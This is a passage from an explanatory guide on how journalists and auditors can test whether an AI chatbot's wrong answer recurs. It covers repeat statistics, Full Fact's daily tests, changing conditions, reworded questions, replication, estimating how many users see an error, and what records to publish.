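The intervals above assume independent answers, but answers collected in a single afternoon usually aren't independent, for the reasons given in the section on repeats.

In the extreme case, all the answers on any one day are the same, so each day provides only one independent observation. With 60% of answers wrong, the interval would then depend on how the newsroom had spread its 20 repeats:

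| Schedule | Independent observations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One a day for 20 days | 20 | 39% to 78% |
| Two a day for ten days | 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Four a day for five days | 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Twenty on one day | 1 | Too wide to be useful |

The newsroom asks twice a day from 3 to 12 October. Its interval should be between 39–78% at the narrowest and 31–83% at the widest, and it gets wider the more often the two answers from the same day agree.

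The order of the errors matters too. If both answers were wrong on the first six days and right on the last four, the overall rate would still be 60%. But by chance, all six wrong days would come before the four right ones only once in 210 times. It is more likely that something changed on the seventh day, so the newsroom should report when the errors stopped instead of an average rate.

### Full Fact's daily questions

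Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the ten-week daily test described earlier, is the first in a series of reports. Its 22 hand-graded questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names those five in its coverage of what seems to be the same report.

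Full Fact used five criteria:

- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether the chatbot gives essentially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
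- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

It makes sense to score consistency and accuracy separately, because a chatbot can give the same outdated benefit rate every day.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the false claim at the centre of some of the more sensitive civic questions. Recurring problems included outdated information, missing caveats about the UK's four nations and uneven sourcing. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Errors that lasted from day to day may therefore have been a bigger problem than sudden switches, despite the report's title.

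Asking a question once a day for ten weeks produces 70 answers per chatbot. If none of them is wrong, the true error rate is probably below about 4%. But if a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, one answer a day can't show whether its error rate changed. A chatbot with a constant 50% error rate would produce that pattern by chance about one week in four. An auditor who wants to explain the switch needs to repeat the question several times on both days.

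### Changing one condition at a time

The reader was logged in with memory on, while the newsroom tested in clean sessions. To find out whether such differences matter, the newsroom changes one condition at a time and keeps the rest as they were. It runs all the versions over the same ten days. These are the invented results:

| What changed | Errors in 20 repeats |
|---|---|
| Nothing (website, logged out, connection in the state) | 12 |
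| Connection in another state | 11 |
| Logged in, with memory on | 13 |
| Question in Spanish | 14 |
| Phone app instead of website | 3 |

Only the phone app's error rate clearly differs from the website's. If the two had the same error rate and the answers were independent, a gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The other differences are too small to interpret. With 20 repeats under each condition, the newsroom has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 60% to 18%, but it would often miss a smaller one. Because it tried four changes and picked out the largest difference, it should confirm the app result with new repeats.

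Language is worth testing even when the user's location stays the same, because assistants may use sources in a different language from the question. Suzgun and colleagues asked about stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. According to Stanford University's research institute HAI, nine of the ten websites that the models cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia ranked first. An error in a Hindi answer could therefore remain even after someone corrects the relevant Hindi page.

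### The same question in other words

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. People with worrying results could have concluded that they were healthy. Google then removed the overviews for searches such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust pointed out, according to Android Authority, that a search for "lft reference range" (liver function test) still produced the same incorrect summaries. Anyone who had retested only the reported wording would have concluded that Google had fixed the error.

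The difference between the wordings may not have lasted long. Storyboard18 reports that independent checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no overviews for any of the wordings tested, although Google still offered to answer the questions in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Google may have extended the removal, or the overviews may not have appeared during those checks. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google does not comment on individual removals, so its public statements don't show which explanation is correct.

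The newsroom should therefore write several versions of its question before it contacts the company. It might add "What's the last day I can register to vote?" and "Can I still register on 22 October?", naming the state in each. It should test each version repeatedly and withhold some of them from the company. If the company later corrects its answer to the reported question, the newsroom can use the withheld versions to check whether those answers have been corrected too.

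### Can a second team get it?

A second team should use its own accounts, network and graders, and work only from the newsroom's written instructions. If the team has to ask the newsroom which setting to use, the instructions are incomplete.

The second team is unlikely to also get exactly 12 errors in 20 answers. If both teams face the same error rate and the answers are independent, the second team should find between 6 and 18 errors about 95% of the time. Ten errors would therefore be a successful replication. If the second team finds only three, the newsroom should look for a difference in the conditions before it publishes.

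A larger replication can also show whether a problem extends beyond the original error. The EBU, for example, organised its 2025 study partly to find out whether the problems in the BBC's first round were "isolated or systemic". The results support the BBC's general finding about news answers, but confirming a particular wrong answer requires asking the same question again.

### When the company could not reproduce it

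Companies sometimes say they could not reproduce a reported error, which can be true even when the error is real. If an error occurs in 10% of conversations, an employee who tries five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it. The employee may also have used a different product or tested after a correction. Google's successful retest of the claims in Full Fact's trial, for example, used the Gemini website, while Full Fact had used the API.

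Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports errors, some of which Google could reproduce. Full Fact searched Google Lens, Google's image search tool, with screenshots from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the AI Overviews did not identify inauthentic content or contained false information about the images. In four cases, they repeated the false claim posted with the video on social media.

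Google's AI Overviews changed from one search to the next, so Full Fact often could not get the same response twice. Google replied that it had reproduced some of the errors, and blamed the visual search results rather than the AI Overviews. That explanation may help Google fix the problem, but the answers are just as misleading for users.

In the invented case, the newsroom should ask the company how many times it tried, on which dates, with which wording, and on which product and kind of account. It should also run another 20 repeats immediately. Suppose the newsroom again gets 12 errors and the company reports none in 20. If the answers were independent and the conditions identical, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 times. The two sides are probably testing different things, so comparing their records is more useful than arguing over who is right.

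The newsroom should complete its main tests before it contacts the company, since the company may change the answer once it learns of the error. If the deadline is only days away, warning the company matters more than a perfect estimate, but the newsroom can still quickly repeat the query a few times and save the answers first.

### How many people could see it?

The 60% error rate applies to logged-out sessions on the website, but many users may be on the phone app, where the error is much rarer. To estimate how often users see the error, the newsroom recruits 100 people in the state who already use the assistant. They each ask the question once, in their own accounts and on their usual devices, on days spread across the same period. Fifteen get a deadline that is too late. If the volunteers resemble other users, the error rate for users is about 15%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 23%.

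Multiplying this rate by the number of people who ask gives the number likely to see the error. If 20,000 people in the state ask about the deadline, about 3,000 will get a wrong date, or between 1,900 and 4,700 given the interval. Only the company knows how many people ask. If the number could be from 10,000 to 40,000, the range widens to about 900 to 9,300. The newsroom should publish its assumption about how many people ask alongside the result.

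A rare error can affect many people when a product has enough users. Google says 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. If one in 100,000 of them searched for a particular deadline and 2% of those got the wrong date, 500 people would see the error in a month. An auditor who asked the question 20 times would have a 67% chance of missing it.

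Whether 500 wrong answers matter depends on what people do with them. A wrong opening time may lead someone to make a wasted bus journey, but a wrong registration deadline can prevent someone from voting, and a misleading range for a liver test can delay treatment. For errors with serious consequences, the newsroom can justify publishing a warning even when the error rate is low, provided it reports the rate.

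### What can be claimed

Once the tests are complete, the newsroom can classify the error and word its claim to match. The figures in these examples illustrate different possible outcomes:

| Type of error | Evidence | Example of a fair claim |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | The original answer was wrong, but no new repeat was | "The assistant gave one user a wrong deadline on 2 October. We did not see the error in 20 later tests." |
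| Intermittent | Some repeats are wrong, on several days | "The assistant gave a wrong deadline in 12 of 20 tests over ten days." |
| Persistent | All or nearly all repeats are wrong, on every day tested | "The assistant gave a wrong deadline in all 20 tests between 3 and 12 October." |
| Tied to a place or account | The error is much more common under one condition, and new repeats confirm this | "The error appeared in 15 of 20 tests from Ohio and one of 20 from Idaho." |
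| Corrected for one wording only | The reported question now gets correct answers, but other wordings don't | "The assistant now answers the reported question correctly, but got a reworded version wrong in nine of 20 tests." |

An error can belong to more than one of these types. In the invented example, the error is intermittent on the website and seems less common in the phone app.

Calling an error "one-off" describes only what the auditor saw. Other users may have had the same wrong answer, since 20 correct repeats are consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. A claim that an error is persistent needs dates, because the error may disappear the next day. If an error seems tied to an account, the auditor should try several accounts with the same settings, in case the company is running an experiment on one of them. If only one wording gets a correct answer, the auditor can report this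 without accusing the company of patching a single question, because a new web page could have the same effect.

### What to keep and publish

Other people can check the newsroom's result only if it publishes its records as well as its conclusions. For every attempt, it should keep:

- the exact wording of the question and any earlier messages in the conversation
- the date and time, with the time zone
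- the place, including the network location and any location given to the assistant
- the account state: logged in or out, the plan, the memory settings and any custom instructions
- the product, the access surface, whether search was on, and the model label
- the full answer as text
- the citations, with saved copies of the pages
- a screenshot or recording of the whole answer
- the grade, with the official source that supports it

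A model's label may not identify the exact version tested. Full Fact reports that it used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs "without specifying any particular model", so another team can't be sure of testing the same version. An auditor should save both the model name sent in the request and any model name returned with the answer.

The records must include attempts that did not reproduce the error, whether they ended in a correct answer, a refusal, an error message or a crashed session. Without them, readers can't tell 12 errors in 20 attempts from 12 in 2,000. If the newsroom excludes an attempt, for example because the connection turned out to be in the wrong state, it should keep the record and explain the exclusion.

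The newsroom should publish its analysis plan, and any later changes to it, with the results. To prove nobody rewrote the plan after seeing the answers, it can post the plan's checksum publicly before the first repeat. Full Fact publishes its questions, model answers and full analysis in an appendix, so readers can dispute individual grades as well as the totals.

The reader's conversation and the volunteers' accounts may contain details that should stay private, such as a home address or a medical problem. The newsroom can remove these details from the public copy, mark each removal, and let a second team inspect the originals if the people concerned agree. It can also hold back the undisclosed wordings until its last retest, then publish them with the rest.
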